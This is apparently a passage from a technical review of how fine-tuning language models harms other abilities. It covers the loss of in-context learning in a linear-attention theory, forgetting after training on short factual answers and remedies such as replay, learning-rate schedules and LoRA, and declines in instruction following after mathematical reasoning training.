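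In this network the ability is lost rather than suppressed. The new house affects the prediction only through $\theta_0^\top x$, so no choice of examples can make the network apply another town's prices. It would have to relearn a similarity measure. Relearning can begin quickly, because a single training step on prompts with many examples makes $A$ nonzero. Lee, Sohn and Lee prove that the same step raises the zero-shot error, so near this solution, training the network to use examples conflicts with zero-shot accuracy.

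### Training only the value matrix

Since the examples are useless without the similarity measure, an obvious remedy is to freeze it. Lee, Sohn and Lee keep the query-key matrix as pretraining left it, with $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $q = 0$, and train only the value matrix. The zero-shot prediction is now

$$\hat y = (v^\top x)(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x).$$

The second factor is an unavoidable nuisance. With identity covariance it is the squared length of $x$, which averages $d$ but varies from house to house, so no choice of $v$ gives the right answer every time. The best choice points in the direction of $\theta_0$, so write $v = a\theta_0$. In the six-dimensional case the zero-shot error is

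$$80a^2 - 16a + 1,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.1$, where it equals 0.2. In general $a = 1/(d+4)$ and the error is $\sigma^2 + \frac{2}{d+4}\theta_0^\top\Sigma\theta_0$. The proof consists of writing the error as a quadratic in $v$, using the known moments of the normal distribution, and setting its derivative to zero.

An error of 0.2 is worse than the zero that full fine-tuning reaches, but far better than 1. The pretrained network needs about 33 examples to reach 0.2.

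The zero-shot loss has no influence on $c$, because $c$ multiplies the placeholder zero. If $c$ stays at 1, its pretrained value, then with unlimited examples the prediction approaches

$$\left(\theta + \tfrac{1}{d+4}\theta_0\right)^\top x.$$

The network infers the new task correctly from the examples and then adds a small amount of the old one. In six dimensions it adds $0.1\,\theta_0$, so the few-shot error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on every task, including the trained one.

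The harm from value training is easier to see with fewer examples. With twenty, the value-trained network's error on the trained task is 0.39, compared with 0.32 before fine-tuning and 1.09 after training all the weights with $w = 1$. Its error on the same task is lower with no examples (0.2). A drop in accuracy when a developer adds a few examples therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the ability to use them.

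### Adding examples to the loss

The developer can adjust the free number $c$. Lee, Sohn and Lee add an auxiliary few-shot loss, which is the error on prompts that contain solved examples of the trained task. Among the value matrices with the lowest zero-shot error, they then look for the one that does best on these prompts. With unlimited examples, the best choice is $c = (d+3)/(d+4)$, or 0.9 in six dimensions. The network then takes nine tenths of the task from the examples and one tenth from its weights. On the trained task these two parts add up to exactly $\theta_0$, so the few-shot error falls from 0.01 to 0.

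On the opposite task, $-\theta_0$, the two parts work against each other. The examples contribute $-0.9\,\theta_0$ and the weights $+0.1\,\theta_0$, so the network predicts with $-0.8\,\theta_0$ and the error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, four times what it was without the added loss. The general formula for this choice of $c$ is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{(d+4)^2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0),$$

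so the error grows with the distance between the new task and the trained one. In the six-dimensional case, for tasks of length 1, the added loss helps if $\theta$ is within 60 degrees of $\theta_0$ and hurts beyond that. A task at right angles to $\theta_0$ has an error of 0.02 instead of 0.01.

The table gives the errors for the six-dimensional case, with unlimited examples in the last two columns.

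| Training | No examples, trained task | Examples, trained task | Examples, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, both losses | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The trade-off in the last two rows also appears when the examples are limited to twenty. With $c$ chosen to suit that number, the added loss lowers the error on the trained task from 0.39 to 0.24 but raises it on the opposite task from 0.29 to 0.36. Solved examples in the training inputs teach the network to use examples of the trained task rather than examples in general. Similarly, solved RTE examples did not protect mT5's performance on other tasks.

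### Tests on trained networks

The formulas describe the best possible weights, which training might not find. So Lee, Sohn and Lee trained the network, with five dimensions, a noise variance of 0.1 and twenty examples per prompt, and the errors matched the calculated ones. Training all the weights on both losses together gave low errors on the trained task but higher few-shot errors on the opposite one, so the added loss does not make full fine-tuning safe for other tasks. Versions with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, behaved similarly.

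They also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on MMLU. They trained it on 1,000 humanities questions without examples in the prompt. Each target contained the answer and a line of reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. They trained LoRA matrices on the query, key and value weights, or on the value weights alone, so even their "full" fine-tuning left the feed-forward layers unchanged. The table shows percent accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with seven.

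| Training | Humanities, 0 | Humanities, 7 | STEM, 0 | STEM, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Value | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value, both losses | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Before fine-tuning, seven examples raised humanities accuracy by 6.5 points. After all three sets of weights were trained on humanities, seven examples lowered it by 3.2 points, a reversal that the theory predicts. On STEM questions, seven-example accuracy fell by 5.1 points after training all three sets but by only 0.4 after training the value weights. Adding the few-shot loss slightly raised humanities accuracy with examples and lowered STEM accuracy by about six points, also as predicted.

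Other results fit the theory less well. Lee, Sohn and Lee say value-only training preserves few-shot accuracy, but on humanities it fell by 2.4 points, compared with 4.1 when all three sets of weights were trained. Training only the key weights lowered it by just 1.1 points, although the model also learned less. This fits poorly with the theory, which favors leaving the query and key weights unchanged. The theory also gives no reason for the few-shot loss to affect zero-shot accuracy on other subjects, yet zero-shot STEM accuracy was 13 points lower with that loss than without it.

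The differences are also small given the size of the test, which had 1,000 questions across four categories. If the categories were about equal in size, the 1.7-point gap on humanities between value-only and full training with seven examples is about four questions. The paper's standard errors are mostly below half a point, but they measure how much the score varies across three runs on the same questions, not how much it would vary with different questions.

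In another test, the model had to estimate the number of words in each MMLU question, a task it had probably never practised. With seven examples in the prompt, the value-trained model and the fully trained one scored almost the same, at 47.8% and 46.6%.

### How far the result carries over

The calculation does not predict how large models behave, because it relies on three simplifying assumptions. It assumes a network with one linear attention layer, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, with softmax and feed-forward parts, and so has other places to store a new task. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but developers usually stop well before that, and a partly trained network need not have lost its similarity measure. The simplest formulas also assume unlimited examples, while real prompts often contain fewer than ten. The calculation does show that minimizing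 a loss computed without examples does not require the network to keep the mechanism for using them, and can favor removing that mechanism.

The absence of examples from the loss seems to matter a good deal. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single softmax attention layer fine-tuned on prompts that still contain examples. The kinds of input change, but the type of task does not. In this model, attention to the right example keeps getting stronger, even for the original inputs. Interference from the wrong examples can increase or decrease, depending on how the new inputs relate to the old ones, so performance on the original inputs can get worse or improve.

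In a full-sized model, the damage can also be partial. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, gave Llama-2-7B classification problems with arbitrary labels, so that the model had to learn from the examples what each label meant. They measured how much more accurate it was with correctly labelled examples than with swapped labels. The gap was 31 percentage points before fine-tuning and 19 after 5,000 steps of instruction tuning on all the weights. When they froze the attention weights, it stayed at 30. When they froze the feed-forward layers and trained attention, it was 28, so changes to attention alone did little harm. The ability clearly survived, although the confidence intervals overlap and a mixture of instructions is much less narrow than a single task.

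The same experiments suggest that attention is an unreliable measure of this ability. In the linear network, an intact similarity measure is enough for learning from examples. But He and Hu trained another copy of Llama-2-7B to make its attention differ as much as possible between correct and swapped examples, and the difference came within 0.5% of its mathematical maximum. Correct examples still gave no advantage over swapped ones on a question-answering test, though their advantage did grow, to 35 points, on the arbitrary labels.

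*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) gives more direct support for separating the query and key weights from the rest. It studies models that combine ordinary attention with linear layers that need less computation. Fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning weakened these models' ability to find information in long texts, especially in longer ones. In one model, HypeNet-5B, restoring only the query and key weights to their values before fine-tuning raised accuracy on a retrieval test with contexts of 256,000 tokens from 65.4% to 76.4%, without further training. Scores on two mathematics tests fell by only 0.6 and 0.4 points. The changes to the query and key weights evidently caused much of the damage to retrieval but contributed little to the new reasoning skill.

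## Models trained on short factual answers

People often fine-tune chat models to teach them new facts, usually with questions and short answers. The answers are full sentences on many subjects, so the data look far more varied than a list of "True" and "False" labels, but they are narrow mainly in form because nearly every answer is a sentence or two long. Shi and colleagues' experiments, mentioned earlier for the gap between written answers and MMLU, are the most detailed study of how this training affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

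### What the models learned and lost

Shi and colleagues used three chat models with three to four billion weights each: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Phi-4-mini from Microsoft. They trained one copy of each model on 9,600 question-answer pairs from engineering texts and another on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles. The articles came out between May and August 2026, after all three models came out. One training question was how a nanoparticle carrying the drug simvastatin affected stroke damage in the brain, compared with the drug alone. Each training run updated all the weights and went through its dataset once, in 300 steps.

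The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking 512 reworded questions about the facts in the training data, without supplying any source text. Three other language models checked each response against a list of required facts, and a response counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Scores rose by 15.2 points on average. On the biomedical questions, SmolLM3 went from 83 correct answers to 190, a gain of 21 points, though it still missed most of the facts it had trained on. Over the same 300 steps, its pass rate on IFEval, the test of checkable requirements, fell from 71% to 9%.

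The table gives the changes on five general tests across the six fine-tuned models. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems and HumanEval+ of programming problems.

| Test | Average change (points) | Range | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 | 54 |
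| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | – | – |

The tests are small (120 IFEval prompts and 64 HumanEval+ problems), but the drops are much larger than a few unlucky questions could produce. MMLU has no word counts because the researchers scored it using answer probabilities.

Other experiments only partly confirm that written answers suffer most. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, calls to software tools and bar exam questions, and found most of the damage in tests that require a written response. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained two models on facts about 200 fictional authors. Llama-3-8B fit the pattern, losing 21.7 points on IFEval and 3.6 on MMLU. Qwen3-4B lost more on MMLU (19.6 points)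 than on IFEval (9.4), so fact training can evidently damage performance on knowledge tests too.

### Short answers to every request

The answers in Shi and colleagues' training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The researchers propose that training on the short answers makes the model terse wherever the chat template calls for a response, even for requests unrelated to the new facts. This resembles format specialization but is milder, because the wording still varies even though every request gets the kind of answer that suited the training questions. In mathematics, a terse model also leaves out most of its working, including many of the steps that lead to the right result.

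One IFEval prompt asks for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter that met the requirement. After training on the biomedical facts, it wrote only, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The checking program fails this response because of the capital P. It would presumably have passed the same sentence in lowercase, even though one sentence is not a letter, so IFEval scores may understate the damage.

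Shi and colleagues also compared 60 fine-tuned models, produced by applying ten training methods to the same three models with two sets of facts. They divided each fine-tuned model's median response length by that of the original model and compared this ratio with the change in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard, 0.81 for MATH-500 and 0.77 for IFEval, so the models that shortened their responses most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The 60 models share three starting points and one set of test questions, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence, and the correlation doesn't establish that shortening causes the errors.

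The fine-tuned models were more likely to fail when their response was clearly shorter or longer than the original model's. Among BIG-Bench Hard questions that the original model had answered correctly, they failed 83% when their response was less than a quarter of the original length, 15% when it was between 0.8 and 1.25 times that length, and 46% when it was more than 1.25 times as long. The other two tests show the same U shape. When responses change in length after fact training, they nearly always get shorter.

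### Failures that brevity does not explain

The lower IFEval scores after standard fine-tuning do not seem to be due mainly to responses that are too short, such as 20 words when the prompt asks for 300. The pass rate for length requirements fell by only 11 points, from 59% to 48%. It fell by 55 points for formats such as sections and lists, by 76 for required content such as a postscript, and by 77 for required opening or closing phrases.

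These figures rule out the simplest version of the objection, but not a stronger one. Length requirements include upper limits, which a terse response meets automatically, and a 20-word response has little room for three titled sections and a postscript. Requirements that a short response could easily have met are more informative, and the models mostly stopped meeting those too. Ending with a given phrase takes only a few words, yet the pass rate for opening and closing phrases dropped from 90% to 13%. Replying in a specified language takes no extra words, and that rate fell from 100% to 33%, though on just five instructions per model.

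BIG-Bench Hard provides similar evidence that bears more directly on learning from examples, because each prompt contained three solved problems with the reasoning written out as a pattern to copy. Most of the drop in accuracy is due to format, since the marking program often found no answer in the fine-tuned models' responses. Format doesn't explain the whole drop, because among the answers the program could read, the original models got 76% right and the fine-tuned models only 64%.

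Length also doesn't explain the difference between training methods. When responses were close in length to the original model's, models with standard fine-tuning failed 27% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions that the original had answered correctly, compared with 11% for models trained with the replay method described below. So telling a damaged model to write more, or training it on padded answers, might restore the length of its responses without restoring their accuracy.

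Two of the other methods that Shi and colleagues tested partly test whether answer length explains the decline. In Self-Rewrite, the original model rewrites each training answer before fine-tuning. The rewritten answers averaged between 40 and 142 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and the average decline on the five general tests was 11.5 points instead of 28.1, which is consistent with an explanation based on length. But RAFT, which refines the answers and also trains the model on feedback about its own responses, used answers of only 26 to 57 tokens and still reduced the decline to 14.0 points. Short training answers can therefore do less damage if something else keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

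### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues' remedy, InstructReplay, uses 9,600 general instructions, divided equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Before any fine-tuning, the original model answers each instruction once, in its usual chat template, and the developer saves the responses. Each training step then combines 32 question-answer pairs with 32 saved responses and lowers the loss

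$$\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the ordinary loss on the new answers and

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $r$ is an instruction, $z$ is the saved response and $z_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. At each position, the formula compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, $p_0$, with those of the model in training, $p_\theta$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25.

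The gradient of each KL term with respect to the model's raw token scores is $p_\theta - p_0$. Suppose the original model gives "dear" a probability of 0.6 at the start of a letter, and a few hundred steps of fact training have lowered it to 0.1. The penalty pushes the score for "dear" up in proportion to the difference, 0.5. It does nothing where the two models agree. The penalty acts only at the saved positions and affects the rest of the model's behaviour through the shared weights, so which behaviour it protects depends on which text is replayed.

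With InstructReplay, the average decline fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as they did without it. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and dataset, with response length as a fraction of the original model's.

| Text used to hold the model in place | Facts learned (points) | IFEval change | IFEval response length | Average decline |
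|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard fine-tuning) | 15.2 | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | 14.0 | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 |
| Unprompted samples from the original model | 15.6 | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| The instruction dataset's own answers | 15.7 | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| The original model's answers, as plain text | 15.0 | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| The original model's answers, with full probabilities | 15.5 | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 |

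Applying the penalty to the new factual answers barely helped IFEval scores. The ordinary loss pushes the model to change on those same answers, which contain no letters, lists or proofs for the penalty to protect. The comparison is a little unfair because the answers are short, so the penalty applies at only about a tenth as many positions.

The unprompted samples do not have this disadvantage, because the researchers matched their total token count to that of the saved responses. Marek, Cho and colleagues introduced this form of replay for chat models in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). They give the model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and it generates text similar to its pretraining data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the opening of a medical paper, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. They chose unprompted samples because a chat model may not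 be able to invent realistic user requests, and any handwritten set of requests might miss much of what the model knows.

In their own test, which taught the model a language for designing computer chips, this replay almost eliminated forgetting. Shi and colleagues found that it left a 14-point fall on IFEval. The results are easy to reconcile. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, one of them MMLU, and did not test instruction following. Unprompted samples contain no user requests, so they give the model no practice in responding to one. (Shi and colleagues also used their own training settings for this control, so it isn't a test of the full earlier method.)

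The source of the replayed answers also matters. Training on the instruction dataset's own answers led to an average decline of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 for training on the original model's answers to the same instructions. Part of the gap comes from SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one run and 12.3 in the other. About half of the dataset's academic answers began with an empty block for reasoning, which looked like the cause, but MMLU did not recover when the researchers removed the blocks and trained again. Without SmolLM3, the average declines are 5.8 and 2.4 points, so the original model's answers still have an advantage. Training on the original model's full probabilities instead of just the text it had written made little difference.

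InstructReplay takes little compute. The biomedical training took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model (running time multiplied by the number of graphics chips in use), not counting the time to generate the saved answers. The main weakness of the evidence is that the replayed instructions overlap heavily with the tests, since both include mathematics, code and instruction following. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the method preserves abilities missing from the replay data, and they name safety behaviour and the use of long contexts as examples. The replay results, like those for ProMoT, also don't settle whether the terse models' abilities were lost or suppressed, though the steady MMLU scores suggest that the models kept much of their knowledge.

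### The learning rate

Shi and colleagues trained all the weights at a single learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting in studies like this one comes from choosing the learning rate based only on the new task. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, a lower rate with smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but left the score on the general tests 9.27 points higher. Shorter training would not have had the same effect, because the worst forgetting began early, as in the mT5 experiments.

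A lower learning rate is not always enough. On bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best compromise with ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on general abilities. When they allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. Teaching a model new facts seems to pose the same problem. In Prashant and colleagues' experiments with fictional authors, a small learning rate protected Qwen3-4B's IFEval score, but the model answered only 65.8% of the questions about these authors, compared with 83.5% after standard training.

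Their own method varies the rate during training. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the harm a single step can do to old tasks is at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the current loss on the new data, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. They therefore set $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so that the model takes steps half as large when the loss is 4 as when it is 1. The bound may be loose, and the proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one they used, but the schedule worked well. Qwen3-4B answered 83.3% of the author questions and gained half a point on IFEval. Llama-3-8B answered 84.3%, and its IFEval score did not change.

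The schedule eliminated the fall on IFEval without changing the training answers or the loss function, which limits what the shortening experiments can establish. Narrow answers set the direction in which the model drifts, while the size and timing of the training steps strongly influence how far it drifts. Marek and colleagues also found that replay let them train their small models quickly, at a high learning rate, without the usual forgetting.

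### Small adapters

Many developers hope to avoid such damage by training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced the average decline on the general tests from 28.1 points to 13.7, but the models learned only a third as much (5.1 points instead of 15.2). For each point learned, the models lost more on the general tests with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (2.7 points against 1.8). In the worst case, SmolLM3 trained on the engineering facts answered slightly fewer of the new questions than before training, and its IFEval score fell from 71% to 35%.

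LoRA can learn facts if training is aggressive enough. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 facts it did not know, using ten passes over the data and a learning rate 100 times the one Shi and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The model learned 98% of the 3,000, although the test used the same questions as training. As the number of new facts grew, its score fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. It also became less likely to decline to answer, and when many of the training facts shared an answer, it began giving that answer to other questions.

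Prashant and colleagues' results suggest that LoRA's protection largely disappears once it learns as much as full fine-tuning. The researchers chose each method's settings by how well the model scored on the new facts. Qwen3-4B then answered 82.3% of the author questions with LoRA and 83.5% with full fine-tuning, and its IFEval score fell by 9.1 and 9.4 points, respectively. LoRA did somewhat better on Llama-3-8B, whose IFEval score fell by 15.7 points with LoRA and 21.7 with full fine-tuning.

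In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain why studies disagree about this. When they compared each method at its best learning rate for the new task, LoRA learned less and forgot less, matching its reputation. But when they tried a range of rates on GPT-2, a small early model, for every LoRA result there was a full fine-tuning run that forgot less and learned at least as much. The comparison also favoured full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, which they trained on mathematics. In both cases the advantage depended on using the same type of optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a model with 205 million weights. LoRA saves memory, but on this evidence it is mostly a way to change the model less, which a lower learning rate can also do.

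### Adapters trained on instructions

Like training on short factual answers, training on instruction data can make a model worse at following instructions. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, tested LoRA adapters trained on instruction data and found that they often failed to improve instruction following. In the most extreme case, the share of IFEval prompts with every requirement met fell from 25.0% to 14.3%, while the score on a set of numerical problems rose from 13.3% to 63.2%. An adapter trained specifically on numerical reasoning scored 30.9% on the same problems.

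The drop on IFEval may amount to only three prompts, since the figures are consistent with 7 and then 4 passes on a set of 28. Zou repeated the experiment with other random seeds, models and LoRA settings, and for each run subtracted the gain on IFEval from the gain on the numerical problems. The difference was positive in all but one configuration. This supports the claim that an adapter's label is a poor guide to what it improves, but a large numerical gain would make the difference positive even if the IFEval score had risen a little.

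The three models Zou tested gave more consistent results on two other tests. With the instruction adapter, all three scored one to three points lower on IFBench, which also uses a program to check requirements, but higher on FollowBench, which measures instruction following differently. An adapter can therefore improve a model's handling of instructions in one sense without improving its compliance with exact requirements. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' replay controls, in which the IFEval score ended 7.4 points below where it started even with a varied set of instructions, whose answers came from the dataset instead of the model.

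## Models trained to reason on mathematics

Training on short factual answers lowers IFEval scores partly by making responses too brief. Training on mathematics usually makes responses longer. It produces reasoning models, which write out their working (a reasoning trace, or chain of thought) before giving a final answer. Their instruction following can suffer too, possibly because the training changes the weights, because the trace puts hundreds or thousands of words between the user's instruction and the answer, or both.

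### Mathematics problems with extra requirements

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test built from 420 mathematics problems. They range from primary-school word problems to problems from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Each prompt adds one, two or three requirements that a short program can check. For example, the solution might have to contain no commas and end with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" The 15 basic requirements cover length, wording, format, and how a response begins or ends.

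The main score, hard accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the response meets every requirement. Soft accuracy gives partial credit, so a response that meets two of three requirements scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy. Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right.

Of the 23 open models the researchers tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had the lowest, at 7.6%. Size was a poor predictor of hard accuracy, as Qwen3-4B did slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Adding the requirements also lowered mathematical accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

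Most models met fewer requirements on harder problems. Qwen3-32B had a hard accuracy of 73% on the primary-school problems and 18% on AIME. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' limit of 16,384 tokens per response, because a response that is cut off can't end with a required phrase.

These MathIF scores are a poor guide to today's best systems. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, on a test with 58 kinds of checkable requirement. IFBench isn't a mathematics test, so its scores can't be compared with MathIF's. Grok 4.3's score does show that a strong reasoning model can meet exact requirements most of the time, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning training helped or hurt.

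### Accuracy before and after training

To measure the effect of training directly, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, two general and two specialised in mathematics, on DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only the 18,000 that were correct and at most 8,192 tokens long. For reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. One version added a small bonus for using the special tokens that separate the reasoning from the answer.

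Each cell below shows average accuracy on five difficult mathematics tests, followed by hard accuracy on MathIF, both in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 10.0 | 13.6 / 16.0 | 18.9 / 9.3 | 20.7 / 9.8 |
| Supervised | 4.2 / 7.9 | 23.1 / 7.9 | 14.4 / 7.9 | 29.1 / 8.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 12.5 / 7.9 | 32.8 / 7.6 | 24.7 / 7.1 | 40.6 / 8.6 |
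| Reinforcement only | 14.6 / 9.5 | 28.4 / 10.5 | 24.9 / 8.3 | 32.6 / 7.9 |
| Reinforcement with bonus | 11.2 / 11.0 | 24.8 / 14.5 | 23.9 / 7.6 | 32.7 / 7.9 |

Mathematics accuracy rose in all but one case, and hard accuracy on MathIF fell in all but one. Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more intelligent but less obedient, but the table supports this only weakly. The starting models were base models that had never learned to follow instructions well, so their scores could not fall far. Except in Qwen2.5-7B, no drop exceeds nine prompts out of 420, and chance could produce a drop of that size for any one model. The scores after supervised training are all close to 8%, which may be roughly what a model gets by accident, for instance when its usual solution happens to be within a word limit.

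Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. It satisfied 67 prompts before training, 33 after supervised training and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. With the bonus it satisfied 61, but scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics. Supervised training damaged this model more than reinforcement learning did, although it used fewer than half as many problems.

Models that begin as good instruction followers show larger losses. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from. The pass rate on IFEval fell from 90.4% to 78.7% for DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.3-70B, from 81.0% to 58.0% for s1-32B, and from 80.0% to 57.1% for OlympicCoder-32B, a programming model. Scores on FollowBench fell by 9 to 13 points. The models' developers each used their own data and methods, so this comparison is less controlled than the MathIF experiment, but the drops are too large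 to dismiss as noise.

Reinforcement learning improves instruction following when the reward depends on meeting the user's requirements, as *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't train a model to avoid commas when the user asks it to, so these results are not evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

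### Reasoning at answer time

A reasoning model differs from the chat model it came from both in its weights and in what it writes before answering. Asking the same model to answer with and without reasoning first can isolate the effect of the second difference. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, did this with models from one billion parameters up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval requirements met in every model except Mixtral-8x7B. The share fell from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 90.6% to 90.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

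Some of the loss may come from how responses were graded. In one example, the model had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku contained no commas, but the reasoning before it did, and the response was graded as a failure.

Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 cases. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then broke a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation to a response that should have contained only a quotation.

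They suspected that a model pays less attention to the requirements after it has reasoned, and they defined a measure called constraint attention to test this. GPT-4o first marks the prompt tokens that state a requirement. Call this set $C$. While the model writes token $t$ of its answer, layer $l$ gives each earlier token $j$ an attention weight $a_j^{(l,t)}$, averaged over the layer's attention heads. Constraint attention is the mean weight on the marked tokens,

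$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

The researchers averaged attention to the requirements over the answer, then subtracted the average with reasoning from the average without it. The difference was usually positive, meaning that attention was lower with reasoning. On average, it dropped more when reasoning made the response worse than when reasoning improved it, especially in the early and middle layers.

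A drop in attention to the requirements proves little by itself, because attention weights sum to one and a longer text leaves less for each token. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005. After a 300-token trace, each would get 0.002, and the drop would be the same for every token, not specific to the requirements. The contrast between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but Li and colleagues plot it only for two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. It is also only a correlation, and He and Hu's experiments with Llama-2-7B show that attention can be a misleading guide to how a model uses its context.

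Evidence is mixed on whether longer traces do more harm, as they should if distance from the instruction were the main problem. Fu and colleagues found that compliance declined as traces got longer in the three models they examined. When they made a small DeepSeek model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, soft accuracy on the primary-school problems also fell. Li and colleagues, however, found almost no relation between the length of a trace and how much reasoning helped or hurt on the same prompt, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and tests.

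The two results are compatible. Harder problems lead to longer traces, so Fu and colleagues' first comparison does not separate length from difficulty. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt. The "Wait" experiment also avoids it, but it used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeatedly telling a model to continue may disrupt its response in ways that ordinary reasoning does not. Length alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure, at least for the kind of traces Li and colleagues studied.

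Reminding the model of the requirements helped more clearly. When Fu and colleagues repeated them at the end of the trace, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. The model's ability to meet the requirements was therefore suppressed rather than lost. However, the reminder also lowered the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%.

An experiment by Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, shows both causes in the same model. They trained LoRA adapters on up to 3,000 examples, many with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as to write it as a bullet-point plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They kept two adapters, the one that best followed instructions in the trace and the one that best followed them in the final answer. They then used the first to generate the trace and the second to generate the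 answer. The table shows the percentage of requirements that Qwen3-8B met in its final answers.

| Adapter while writing the trace | Adapter while writing the answer | IFEval | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| Trace adapter | Trace adapter | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| Answer adapter | Answer adapter | 84.7 | 61.2 |
| Trace adapter | Answer adapter | 86.2 | 76.4 |

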